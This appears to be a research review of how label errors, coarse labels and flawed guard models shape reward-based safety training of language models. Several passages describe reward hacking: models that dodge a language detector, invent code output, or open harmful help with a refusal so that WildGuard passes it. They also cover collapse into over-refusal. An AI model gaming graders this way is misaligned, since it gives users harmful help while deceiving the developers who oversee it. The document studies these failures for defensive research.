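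In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 prompts, 500 are harmful and 500 are harmless, and 50 of the harmless prompts are lookalikes. The model is rewarded for refusing prompts labelled "harmful" and answering the rest. All the harmful prompts are labelled correctly, but 50 harmless prompts are wrongly labelled "harmful", so the labels have a true-positive rate of 100%, a false-positive rate of 10% and a J of 0.9.

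The overall J for the model's answers is also 0.9. On the 950 correctly labelled prompts, good answers earn a reward of 1 and bad answers earn 0, and on the other 50 the rewards are reversed. Counting all prompts equally, good answers earn a reward 95% of the time and bad answers 5% of the time. Neither calculation depends on which 50 harmless prompts have the wrong label.

If the errors are random, about five of the 50 lookalikes have the wrong label. Answering lookalikes then earns a reward about 90% of the time and refusing them about 10%, so a model that treats similar prompts alike will learn to answer them. If the errors fall on exactly the 50 lookalikes, answering one never earns a reward and refusing one always does, so J for answers to lookalikes is −1.

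| | Random errors | Errors on all 50 lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| J over all prompts | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| J for answers to lookalikes | about 0.8 | −1 |
| What the model learns | answer every harmless prompt | refuse lookalikes, answer other harmless prompts |
| Share of training prompts that earn the reward | 95% | 100% |
| Share of prompts handled correctly | 100% | 95% |

The model with the wrong rule earns the higher reward. A developer who watched only the reward would prefer it.

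When label errors are random, the model can still learn the right behavior, but only if it does not memorize individual prompts. A wrong label in a fixed dataset stays wrong on every pass, so J for that prompt is −1 even if the error arose by chance. A model that memorized individual prompts would learn to refuse all 50. The equation in *Rate or Fate?* avoids this problem because it assumes that errors occur independently each time the grader scores an answer. With fixed labels, the model has to generalize across similar prompts, so that the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones.

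What the model learns therefore depends on the error rate within each kind of prompt it can recognize. If a fraction m of lookalikes have the wrong label, J for answers to them is 1 − 2m, which is positive only when m is below one half. If there had been 200 lookalikes with the same 50 errors, m would be 0.25 and J would be 0.5, so the model could still learn to answer them. Ghosh and colleagues' theorem likewise requires every example's error rate to stay below one half.

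With these error rates, the corrected loss equals the original loss for every prompt labelled "harmful". In the second arrangement, all 50 lookalikes carry that label, so the correction does nothing to stop the model from refusing them.

### Errors tied to the wording of an answer

A grader can also make systematic errors, such as accepting any answer that contains a certain word. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They trained two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and added one kind of error at a time to an otherwise perfect grader.

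| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random flips of 20% or 50% of verdicts on right or wrong answers | slower learning, mostly with a similar end point |
| Rejects right answers in a common layout | slower learning, similar end point |
| Rejects right answers in English | much slower learning |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | stops improving early |
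| Accepts any answer containing "python" | falls almost to zero |

The models learned to avoid wrongful rejections. When the grader rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector. Wrongful acceptances did more damage. Gupta and Joshi report 85.6% accuracy with a perfect grader, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error.

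The last result could not have been predicted from J. A grader with the "python" error still accepts every right answer, so its true-positive rate is 100% and its J cannot fall below zero. According to the equation for random errors, accuracy should therefore rise or stay level. The equation fails here because it assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be rewarded, while this grader rewards one recognizable kind.

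J also changes as the model learns. Suppose 5% of a model's wrong answers initially contain the trigger word. J is then 0.95, which looks excellent. If the model later uses the word in every answer, the grader accepts everything and J falls to 0. Similarly, in the runs where the grader accepted near misses, its false-positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50.

To explain why one word merely stopped progress and another destroyed it, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

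$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

S_t is the set of answers containing the trigger, and A*ᵢ is the advantage answer i would have under a perfect grader. C(t) is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than average. "Certainly" usually opened a normal, mostly correct solution. "python" led the model to write code it could not run and then invent the output. In further runs with three-token phrases as triggers, common phrases with negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear before they could do harm.

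When the researchers halved the range of near misses that the grader accepted, leaving only those on one side of the right answer, the grader made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse. The one-sided reward probably pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

A safety grader that accepted any answer containing an apology would make systematic errors. The damage might be limited on harmful prompts, where apologies usually accompany safe answers. On harmless prompts, apologies usually accompany needless refusals, so the grader would reward those refusals.

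### Why two studies disagree about noisy rewards

Two studies from 2026 have opposite conclusions in their titles about whether noisy data harms reinforcement learning. One of them, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026), examined the wrong-label dataset from *Spurious Rewards*, whose labels were supposed to be incorrect answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At least 16% of these labels were in fact correct, because some problems had several valid answers and some labels were right answers in an unexpected notation. This helps explain why training on wrong labels had seemed to work so well.

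Zhu and Kang trained the same model on 12,769 problems that all had wrong labels. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on clean data, and about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The model earned 149% more reward on average from the wrong labels than from the right ones, because the wrong labels were mistakes it already tended to make.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. With probability p, they reversed every test result for a whole group of answers, and they drew new errors each time a problem came up. Reversing a whole group turns each advantage A into −A, so if there are no other penalties, the expected advantage is

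$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

For this kind of error, J equals 1 − 2p. At p = 0.2, training therefore keeps 60% of its expected signal, and that signal points in the right direction on average.

| | Zhu and Kang | Plesner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | mathematics | short Python programs |
| Source of errors | the model's own mistakes | random reversals |
| Same error on every pass? | yes | no |
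| Loss at low error rates | 1.5 points at 10% | under 1 point up to 20% |
| Loss at higher error rates | 9.8 points at 100% | 2.0 points at 30%, much more from 40% |

The two losses in the first column are averages over several benchmarks. The studies hardly conflict at low error rates. The 95% interval for the estimate at 20% reversals runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, which includes the 1.5-point loss that Zhu and Kang measured at 10%.

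Gupta and Joshi's October synthesis reconciles the two conclusions by distinguishing two kinds of noise. Label flips that are redrawn at random cancel out over time, whereas wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes keep reinforcing them. Other results from the same two studies support this reading. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the random errors with verdicts from a small language model, whose mistakes could be systematic, accuracy peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave rose. With a larger judge, accuracy reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 achieved with clean labels. Each result comes from a single run, and the two judges differed in both their error rates and the kinds of errors they made.

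Zhu and Kang also tested natural errors in a task where models turn questions into database queries. Annotators had made mistakes in 372 of 600 training examples, and correcting them raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models. A method that corrects for random errors gave no consistent improvement on the uncorrected data. It failed on the mathematics problems even when the researchers supplied the true error rate.

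Random errors are safer than systematic ones, but they are not always harmless, and their effect also depends on the model and set-up. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B lost only about 4 points on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. J was 0.4 in the Llama run, which should only have slowed learning. In another study they cover, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and set-up.

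None of these experiments trained a model on safety labels; they all used mathematics, code, database queries or science questions. Plesner and colleagues' small check on graduate-level science found almost no loss at 30% reversals. A wrong answer key in mathematics withholds the reward from the right answer but rewards only one of many possible wrong answers, whereas a wrong safety label always rewards the wrong choice when the only options are refusing and answering. Safety-trained models already often refuse lookalikes, so labels that wrongly reward those refusals would resemble the self-reinforcing mistakes in Zhu and Kang's data.

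How often safety labels contain such clusters has to be measured. *WildGuard*'s annotators agreed only moderately on which prompts were harmful, and their disagreements were probably not spread evenly over questions about bread and questions about poison. An overall error rate does not show whether the errors are clustered. In the example with 1,000 prompts, checking 100 at random would turn up about five wrong labels whether the errors were scattered or clustered. A developer would have to check the lookalikes separately to find out whether five of those 50 labels were wrong or all of them.

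## What correct but coarse labels can and cannot determine

Labels can all be correct and still fit several rules. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video-game agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin, which was usually at the end of the level. Every reward was correct, but the agent learned to go to the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and still went to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) attributes such failures to underspecified feedback, meaning feedback that fits more than one goal.

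More training on the same levels would not have helped. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level non-distinguishing if pursuing the unintended goal perfectly also achieves the intended one. Such levels give no signal against the unintended goal. In safety training, lookalike prompts are the distinguishing cases.

Better prompts can therefore close this gap, but not the one that comes from the label itself. The label "harmful" covers both an insult and a weapon recipe, so a model could earn full reward on every possible prompt without treating the two differently.

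### Labels as sets of finer labels

Fotakis, Kontonis and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning from Coarse Labels*, treat a coarse label as a set of fine labels. Suppose the fine labels are dog and cat breeds. A dog expert names each dog's breed but labels every cat "cat", which stands for the set of all cat breeds. A cat expert does the reverse. The learner sees only the set that contains the true label.

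Whether this is enough depends on how much of the difference between two possible truths survives the coarsening. Let D¹ and D² be two distributions over fine labels, and let the subscript π mark the coarse labels they produce. The coarsening is α-information-preserving if, for every such pair,

$$\text{TV}(D^1_\pi, D^2_\pi) \ge \alpha \cdot \text{TV}(D^1, D^2)$$

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If the two experts each label a random half of the images, α is ½. Fotakis and colleagues prove that when α is above zero, any method that learns from averages over the data, as nearly all standard methods do, can also learn from the coarse labels. With k fine labels, estimating one average to within τ takes a number of examples that grows, apart from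 logarithmic factors, as

$$\frac{k^4}{\tau^3 \alpha^2}$$

For a binary safety label, α is zero. If one stream of harmful requests is 90% insults and 10% weapon recipes, and another has the proportions reversed, the distance between them is 0.8. With binary labels, both streams are 100% "harmful" and the distance is 0. *Mean Estimation from Coarse Data* (2026) similarly shows that coarse measurements can leave two different truths indistinguishable even with infinitely many samples.

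Zhang, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2019), in *Learning from Indirect Observations*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes into four groups, such as "bird, deer, frog" and "horse, cat, dog", and measured how often a network predicted the original class.

| Training labels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 60,000 coarse | 38.7 |
| 60,000 coarse and 10,000 fine | 90.1 |
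| 60,000 fine | 93.1 |

A network that always found the right group and guessed within it would score 40%. The network therefore learned to identify the groups from the coarse labels, but learned nothing measurable about how to tell their members apart. Adding the 10,000 fine labels brought accuracy close to the maximum, but there was no run on the fine labels alone, so it is unclear how much the coarse labels contributed.

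If reviewers gave a fine label to a random 2% of prompts, Fotakis and colleagues' α would rise from 0 to 0.02. The task would no longer be impossible, but their bound would require 2,500 times as many examples as it would if every prompt had a fine label.

The fine labels have to cover every class, however. *Arbor* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) considers a collection of ship photographs in which some labels read "container ship" and others only "cargo ship". Bulk carriers are cargo ships too, but none are labelled as bulk carriers. Ordinary training scores a "cargo ship" label by the total probability the model gives to all types of cargo ship, regardless of how the model divides that total. Because only some types have labels of their own, the model learns to give those types all the probability, and it classifies a bulk carrier as a container ship.

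If q is the chance that an image of a certain type gets only the coarse label, and p* is the true probability of that type given the image x, then

$$P(\text{fine label} \mid x) = (1 - q)\,p^*$$

If a type has no fine labels, q is 1 and the right-hand side is zero whatever p* is. Even a learner that knew every q could recover only the combined probability of these unnamed types. On three image collections with 90% coarse labels, seven standard classifiers recognized at most 17% of images from unnamed types as "right group, unknown type". Mohammad and Younis's method, which models how labels become coarse, recognized 76 to 85%. It assumes that, within a class, whether an image gets a coarse or fine label does not depend on the image. Safety reviewers might well violate that assumption by giving fine labels mainly to the clearest cases.

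### How coarse and fine labels help each other

Coarse labels can reduce the number of fine ones a model needs. Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020), in *Strength from Weakness*, analyse a method in which a model first learns an internal representation from m cheap labels and then uses it to learn a finer task from n expensive ones. Suppose the error on the cheap task falls as m^(−a), and m grows as n^b. The excess error on the fine task, meaning the error above that of the best predictor, then falls roughly as

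$$n^{-ab}$$

up to a limit of 1/n. In the typical case a is ½. If m grows as n², b is 2 and the error falls as 1/n, instead of the usual 1/√n. Quadrupling the fine labels then cuts the excess error to a quarter instead of a half, provided the number of coarse labels grows sixteenfold.

The result depends on the two tasks being related, in the sense that some representation must both solve the coarse task and predict the fine label well. Safety probably meets this condition only in part. Judging whether a request would hurt someone draws on much of the same knowledge as judging how badly, but a representation that kept only what the yes-or-no task needs would discard information about severity.

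Training on fine labels can also help a model make coarse distinctions. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified model of images in which some features are common to a whole class and others belong to one subclass. Hard images lack the common features. The paper proves that a two-layer network trained on coarse labels learns only the common features and fails on hard images, while one trained on fine labels learns both kinds of feature and classifies hard images correctly. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) describes a skin-disease classifier that needed very specific disease labels to match dermatologists on a binary decision. In safety data, alarming words would be the common feature, and a request to read someone's messages in secret would be a hard case because it lacks them.

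Splitting the harmless class may help too. *BackSplit* (2025), a study of medical images, proves that merging classes can only reduce Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. Information is lost whenever the merged classes differ in ways that matter for the target. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones differ in this way from questions about bread, although both are labeled "harmless".

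### How a model can correct the labels it learns from

Labels often come from a crude rule or a small model, and a stronger model trained on them can be more accurate than the rule or model that produced them. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. In the first large experiments with language models, a GPT-4-level model trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two, according to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026).

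Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a teacher that labels some examples and abstains on the rest, and a student trained on those labels. The student may be more accurate than the teacher on the labelled examples, which they call pseudolabel correction, and may also do well on the examples the teacher skipped, which they call coverage expansion.

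The teacher in their main example is a rule that labels film reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible", and leaves reviews with neither word unlabeled. A student whose only input is which words occur can copy this rule exactly, including its mistakes. It then has zero training error but can only guess on the reviews the teacher left unlabeled.

Copying the teacher's mistakes is harder if the student's representation reflects meaning. Suppose the student treats a review and its neighbours, such as its paraphrases, alike, and the teacher labels the review wrongly but many of its neighbours correctly. To reproduce the wrong label, the student would have to get those neighbours wrong too, which would add more error than it removes.

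The expansion condition makes this precise. Among examples of one true class, let B be those the teacher labelled correctly and A those it labelled wrongly. For every relevant subset U of B that makes up more than a small share q of B, the condition requires

$$P(N(U) \mid A) > c \cdot P(U \mid B)$$

where N(U) is the set of U's neighbours. If U is 40% of the correctly labelled examples and c is 1, its neighbours must include more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. Each relevant subset consists of the examples in B that one possible student would classify correctly and label the same as all their neighbours.

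Let e be the teacher's error rate and d the share of examples on which student and teacher disagree. If the student always treats neighbours alike, e is below one half, and q and d are not too large, then

$$\text{student's true error} \le d + e\left(1 - \tfrac{3c}{2}\right)$$

If e is 20%, d is 16% and c is 1, the student's true error is at most 6%. Without expansion, it could be as high as 36%. Lang and colleagues also prove a version of this bound for students that treat most neighbours alike most of the time.

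They tested the theory on the film reviews with a simple classifier on top of a pretrained text encoder. The student's figures are the worst of five runs.

| True class | Measured c | Teacher's error (%) | Student's error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.85 | 11 | 4 |
| Positive reviews | 0.50 | 33 | 35 |

The student corrected the teacher's errors where expansion was strong but not where it was weak. On the reviews the teacher hadn't labeled, its error rates were 16% and 29%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

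This qualifies the earlier conclusion about systematic label errors. Even if every lookalike were mislabelled as harmful, a model might still learn to answer them, provided it represented "kill a Python process" similarly to "stop a Python process", which is correctly labelled harmless. But lookalikes and toxic prompts were already highly similar in the models that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* measured, so a safety trainer cannot assume that a model will represent lookalikes as close to correctly labelled harmless prompts.

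### Newer theories of weak supervision

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) traces the student's gain to examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the teacher can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. Other examples contain only one of the two. The teacher's labels are unreliable where the easy pattern is missing, so the student has to learn the hard pattern from the examples that contain both. How well it does depends on the number of those examples, not the size of the dataset.

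The prompt "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" contains both an alarming word and an evident harm. A model that learned about harm from such prompts could also refuse harmful requests that use bland language. But a rule about alarming words fits the same prompts equally well.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse linear models trained on data where the usual cue misleads on a minority of examples. A student trained on enough of the teacher's labels always beats the teacher if the minority's share is the same in both models' training data. If the shares differ, the student may fail to improve on the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink as the squared difference grows. Such a mismatch could arise if a grader is developed on data with few lookalikes and then applied to a training set full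 of them.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) comes closest to the claim that a weak signal draws out existing knowledge. In the paper's setup, pretraining has already narrowed a task down to a small subspace of the strong network's features but has not found the exact direction within it. Training on a weak model's scores then finds that direction. The number of examples needed grows roughly as s^(3/2), where s is the subspace's dimension, and does not depend on the much larger input dimension. The weak model's errors limit how precisely the strong network can find the direction.

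The proof assumes two-layer networks, neurons already sorted by task, and a weak model whose direction is nearly correct. A grader that reacts to alarming words would violate the last assumption, because it would train the strong model towards the wrong feature.

A student model that copies all of its teacher's labels gains nothing over the teacher. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) show in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* that a student's advantage over its teacher depends on how much the two disagree. Greater capacity, stronger regularization and early stopping can all keep a student from copying. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* adds that a student without any of these can still outperform the teacher if it sees too few examples to reproduce the teacher exactly. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*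 (2026), an early-stopped student copies the simpler components of the teacher's answers while the rest barely change. These protections can fail, however, and Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that strong language models overfitted wrong labels in mathematics.

### Five kinds of request

None of these theories is about refusal, so applying them to safety training is an inference. The following small example uses invented severity scores to show what the theories imply.

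| Request | Binary label | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| An insult aimed at a classmate | harmful | 1 |
| Help with stealing a parked car | harmful | 2 |
| A plan to poison a relative | harmful | 3 |
| Instructions for a mass-casualty weapon | harmful | 4 |
| How to kill a Python process | harmless | 0 |

A model can either refuse or answer each of the five kinds of request, so there are 32 possible rules. Only one rule fits binary labels on all five kinds. If the training data omit the lookalike, the Python question, two rules fit, because no label shows whether to answer it. Binary labels therefore determine which requests the model should refuse, but only among the kinds that the prompts cover.

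It leaves the order of severity open. There are 24 ways to rank the four harmful kinds, and all of them fit the binary labels equally well. So do all 15 ways of sorting the four into categories of harm. Finer labels narrow the choice:

| Labels | Refusal rules left | Severity orders left |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, without the lookalike | 2 | 24 |
| Binary, all five kinds | 1 | 24 |
| Binary, plus "the weapon is worse than the insult" | 1 | 12 |
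| Binary, plus severity scores for every harmful kind except the weapon | 1 | 4 |
| Binary, plus severity scores for all four harmful kinds | 1 | 1 |

When only the weapon lacks a score, it could still belong anywhere in the order, much like the bulk carriers that no label named.

A language model would probably rank the weapon as more harmful than the insult anyway, because its pretraining text describes weapons that way. The binary reward gives the same penalty for helping with either request, so it does not correct this ranking if it is wrong. If the training set holds 1,000 requests for insults and 10 for weapons, a model that refuses every insult and helps with every weapon earns 99% of the available reward.

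Matched pairs strengthen the boundary in another way. Take "How do I kill a person?" and "How do I kill a Python process?", and a simple classifier with one weight for the shared words and one for the edited words. Let p₁ and p₀ be the probabilities of "harmful" that it gives to the harmful and the harmless version. If x is the shared feature and r₁ and r₀ are the two versions of the edited one, the updates under cross-entropy are proportional to

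$$\Delta w_{\text{shared}} \propto (1 - p_1 - p_0)\,x, \qquad \Delta w_{\text{edited}} \propto (1 - p_1)\,r_1 - p_0\,r_0$$

At the start both probabilities are 0.5, so the update to the shared weight is zero and the model learns only from the difference between "a person" and "a Python process". *PairCFR* (2024) derives this tendency and warns that it may lead the model to neglect useful features that the edits never change. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) raises the same problem. Pairs that only vary the victim of "kill" might teach the model nothing about secret surveillance. They also leave all 24 severity orders possible, because the labels are still binary.

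### Where a reward-trained model departs from the theory

The impossibility results concern what labels can determine on their own, but a language model starts with a great deal of other information. It may therefore rank harms correctly by severity even when the reward does not determine the ranking. Most of the theory also assumes a fixed list of fine-grained classes and examples drawn from a fixed distribution. In practice, harms overlap, new ones appear, and in reinforcement learning the model generates the answers it learns from. With GRPO, a prompt's label has no effect when every sampled answer earns the same reward. Lang and colleagues' theorem also requires a student model that treats paraphrases alike, but many jailbreaks work by rewording a request.

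Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, offer some evidence from reinforcement learning experiments. They trained models with GRPO and binary rewards on only eight mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's reward rose for 302 steps before levelling off, and the model gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct reached its maximum reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points.

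Qwen's earlier exposure to MATH-500 may inflate its gain. A second experiment avoids this problem by using only Llama. After supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, a Llama model could generalize from weak rewards where it had previously failed. Fine-tuning on solutions to the same problems without the reasoning did not have this effect. The model's earlier training therefore affected what it learned from one-bit rewards.

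*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a condition under which a reward for the final verdict also teaches a model about the steps behind it. The steps must largely determine the verdict. In safety training, the link between them is weak because a rule about wording often produces the right verdict too. Including prompts that have similar wording but need different verdicts strengthens the link, because a rule about wording gets some of them wrong.

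*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that if the training data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step-by-step feedback. This result favours coarse rewards, but it only concerns learning to earn the reward. A binary safety reward is the same whichever of the 24 severity orders the model has learned, so the theorem doesn't show that the model will learn the correct one.

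## Whether graders mistake refusal wording for safety

The grader that supplies a model's training reward can learn to react to surface cues, just as the model can. Many graders are guard models, such as WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, which are language models fine-tuned on labelled examples to classify an answer as harmful or harmless. If almost every refusal in a guard's training data is harmless, the guard can learn to classify answers by whether they refuse instead of by what they contain.

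### What guard models learn from

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined two training datasets for guards. One is WildGuardMix, the data behind WildGuard. The other is GR-Train, the data behind GuardReasoner, a family of guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. These are the counts for answers to harmful prompts:

| Answer | Label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
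|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal | harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance | harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance | harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

The 114 harmful refusals make up 0.26% of the GR-Train answers. A refusal can be harmful because a model may decline a request and then fulfil it anyway. Harmful refusals are rare in the data because developers tend to take safe answers from models with safety training, which usually refuse, and harmful answers from models without it, which usually comply. The rule "a refusal is harmless" makes no mistakes on WildGuardMix, which can happen even when every label is correct.

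### How often a refusal sentence changes the verdict

To test whether guards follow this rule, Feng and colleagues took 282 harmful answers from WildGuard's test set and put a short refusal in front of each, leaving the rest unchanged. They tried three wordings of the refusal. A guard failed on an answer if it classified the original as harmful but classified it as harmless after at least one of the refusals was added. As a control, they used three sentences that were not refusals, including one about the capital of France.

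| Guard | Training data | Failures with a refusal (%) | Failures with another sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | undisclosed | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | undisclosed | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | undisclosed | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | undisclosed | 6.0 | 3.9 |
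| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

A bare apology changed 7.1% of WildGuard's verdicts, and a complete, apologetic refusal changed 37.7%, which suggests that the guard responds to the idea of refusing and not just to the word "apologize". WildGuard had detected only 67.4% of the harmful answers without an added refusal, so the complete refusals undid more than half of its correct detections. Refusals in the middle or at the end of an answer also changed verdicts.

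The two guards trained on Aegis2 data reacted barely more to refusals than to the control sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added safe answers that often do something other than refuse, such as explaining the danger or suggesting an alternative. This fits the idea that the training data cause the shortcut. But the guards also differ in size and underlying model, and Feng and colleagues did not retrain any guard on rebalanced data, which would test the idea more directly.

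General-purpose language models can have a similar bias when they act as judges. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 models from 2024 or earlier on pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right verdict was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points and GPT-4o by 83, while Command R preferred the other copy by 49. When the judges compared answers from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 points. Judges that agreed more with people were not consistently better at ignoring the apologies.

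### Disabling the shortcut

Feng and colleagues removed most of the effect without retraining the guards. They froze each guard's parameters and gave every attention head and neuron an on/off switch. An optimizer then set the switches so that the components left on reproduced the guard's correct verdicts and the others reproduced its mistakes. They then permanently disabled the second group, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components.

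The repair cut the average failure rate across the seven treated guards from 16.4% to 3.4%. WildGuard's rate fell from 37.7% to 2.9%, but GuardReasoner-1B still failed on 11.7% of answers. The average F1 score on unmodified answers barely changed, and the guards could still recognize genuine refusals. The repair also worked on another dataset and on refusal wording elsewhere in the answer, but these tests used the same three wordings as the repair itself, so other wordings might still fool the guards.

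### What the flaw does to a reward

The published figures give a rough estimate of J, the grader's true-positive rate (safe answers passed) minus its false-positive rate (harmful answers passed). On its own test set, WildGuard passes about 98% of safe answers and 33% of harmful ones, so J is 0.65. If every harmful answer opens with the most effective refusal, WildGuard passes about 70% of them and J falls to 0.28. After the repair, J on the same modified answers is about 0.66.

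Even at 0.28, J is positive, and a genuine refusal still has the best chance of earning the reward, so a model that often samples genuine refusals should learn to give them. The flaw matters more when a group of sampled answers contains no genuine refusals, because GRPO would then tend to favour harmful answers that open with a refusal over those that do not.

It also matters when a second reward pays for helpfulness. Suppose the reward is the product of WildGuard's verdict and a helpfulness score, and that the helpfulness scores are the invented ones below:

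| Answer to a harmful prompt | Chance of passing | Helpfulness | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine refusal | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Harmful answer | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Harmful answer that opens with a refusal | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

A harmful answer disguised as a refusal, the worst behaviour for a developer, now gets the highest reward. The error is systematic because it is triggered by recognizable wording that the model can learn to produce. AlphaAlign's phrase check is even easier to satisfy on harmful prompts because it looks only for refusal phrases and ignores the rest of the answer.

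The same flaw can distort evaluations. WildGuard gave a perfect safety rating to the model that Qwen trained on safety alone. The rating would be much the same if some responses had opened with a refusal and then given harmful help, although nothing in Qwen's results suggests that any did.

### An experiment with WildGuard as the reward

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) came close to testing directly whether graders mistake refusal wording for safety. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO in two 300-step runs. On harmful prompts, the reward was WildGuard's estimated probability that the answer was harmless. On other prompts, it was the estimated probability that the answer was not a refusal. Two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3Guard, judged the training answers without affecting the reward.

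The next table uses gpt-oss's judgements of answers to harmful prompts. The totals are calculated from the study's figures.

| Run | Answers | First 50 steps (%) | Steps 150–299 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All harmful answers | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| 1 | Harmful answers that WildGuard confidently passed | 0.95 | 2.01 |
| 2 | All harmful answers | 13.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | Harmful answers that WildGuard confidently passed | 1.18 | 1.54 |

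Training made the model much safer overall, but harmful answers that WildGuard missed became more common. Most of the increase came from answers that opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for, which is the behaviour WildGuard's flaw would reward.

The evidence is still thin. The rise was statistically significant only in the first run. Qwen3Guard's labels showed no clear rise, and it labeled only 18 of 310 such late answers unsafe. Qwen3Guard might share WildGuard's flaw, or gpt-oss might have wrongly flagged safe answers. No person checked the answers from these runs. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the training with a guard that is not misled by refusal wording, so the link to this flaw remains an inference.

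In the same study, Lee and colleagues compared two rewards from Jev, a commercial safety judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. Some runs used the probability itself as the reward, and others rounded it to a binary verdict. In two Llama runs with the binary reward, the share of answers that Qwen3Guard classified as harmful but Jev passed with high confidence rose from 2.4% to 3.9% and from 2.0% to 3.7%. In the matching runs with the probability reward, it fell from 1.5% to 0.5% and from 1.7% to 1.3%.

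Two answers that both pass a binary verdict can still receive different probabilities. With the binary reward, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts had eight identical rewards and so taught the model nothing, compared with 70 to 75% when the reward was a probability. But a later breakdown found a significant rise only on health prompts, and gpt-oss did not confirm that rise. These runs suggest that binary rewards make a judge's blind spots more damaging, but they don't show that refusal wording was the cause.

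### Collapse into refusal

Reward hacking can also make a model refuse too much. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists over-refusal, inventing visual evidence, and falling back on a template as the main forms of hacking in a task where a model sees an image and a question and must decide whether to answer. The Qwen team expected a safety-only reward to carry a similar risk, so it also tried a hybrid reward that scored helpfulness and discouraged refusals.

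Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, suspect such a collapse in their own experiments. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO against a learned reward model, a network that scores answers after training on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared this with methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers directly, and with a hybrid that uses both kinds of training. Attack success for the 7B model was:

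| Training method | Adversarial prompts from AdvBench (%) | SALAD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the reward model | 62.2 | 66.5 |
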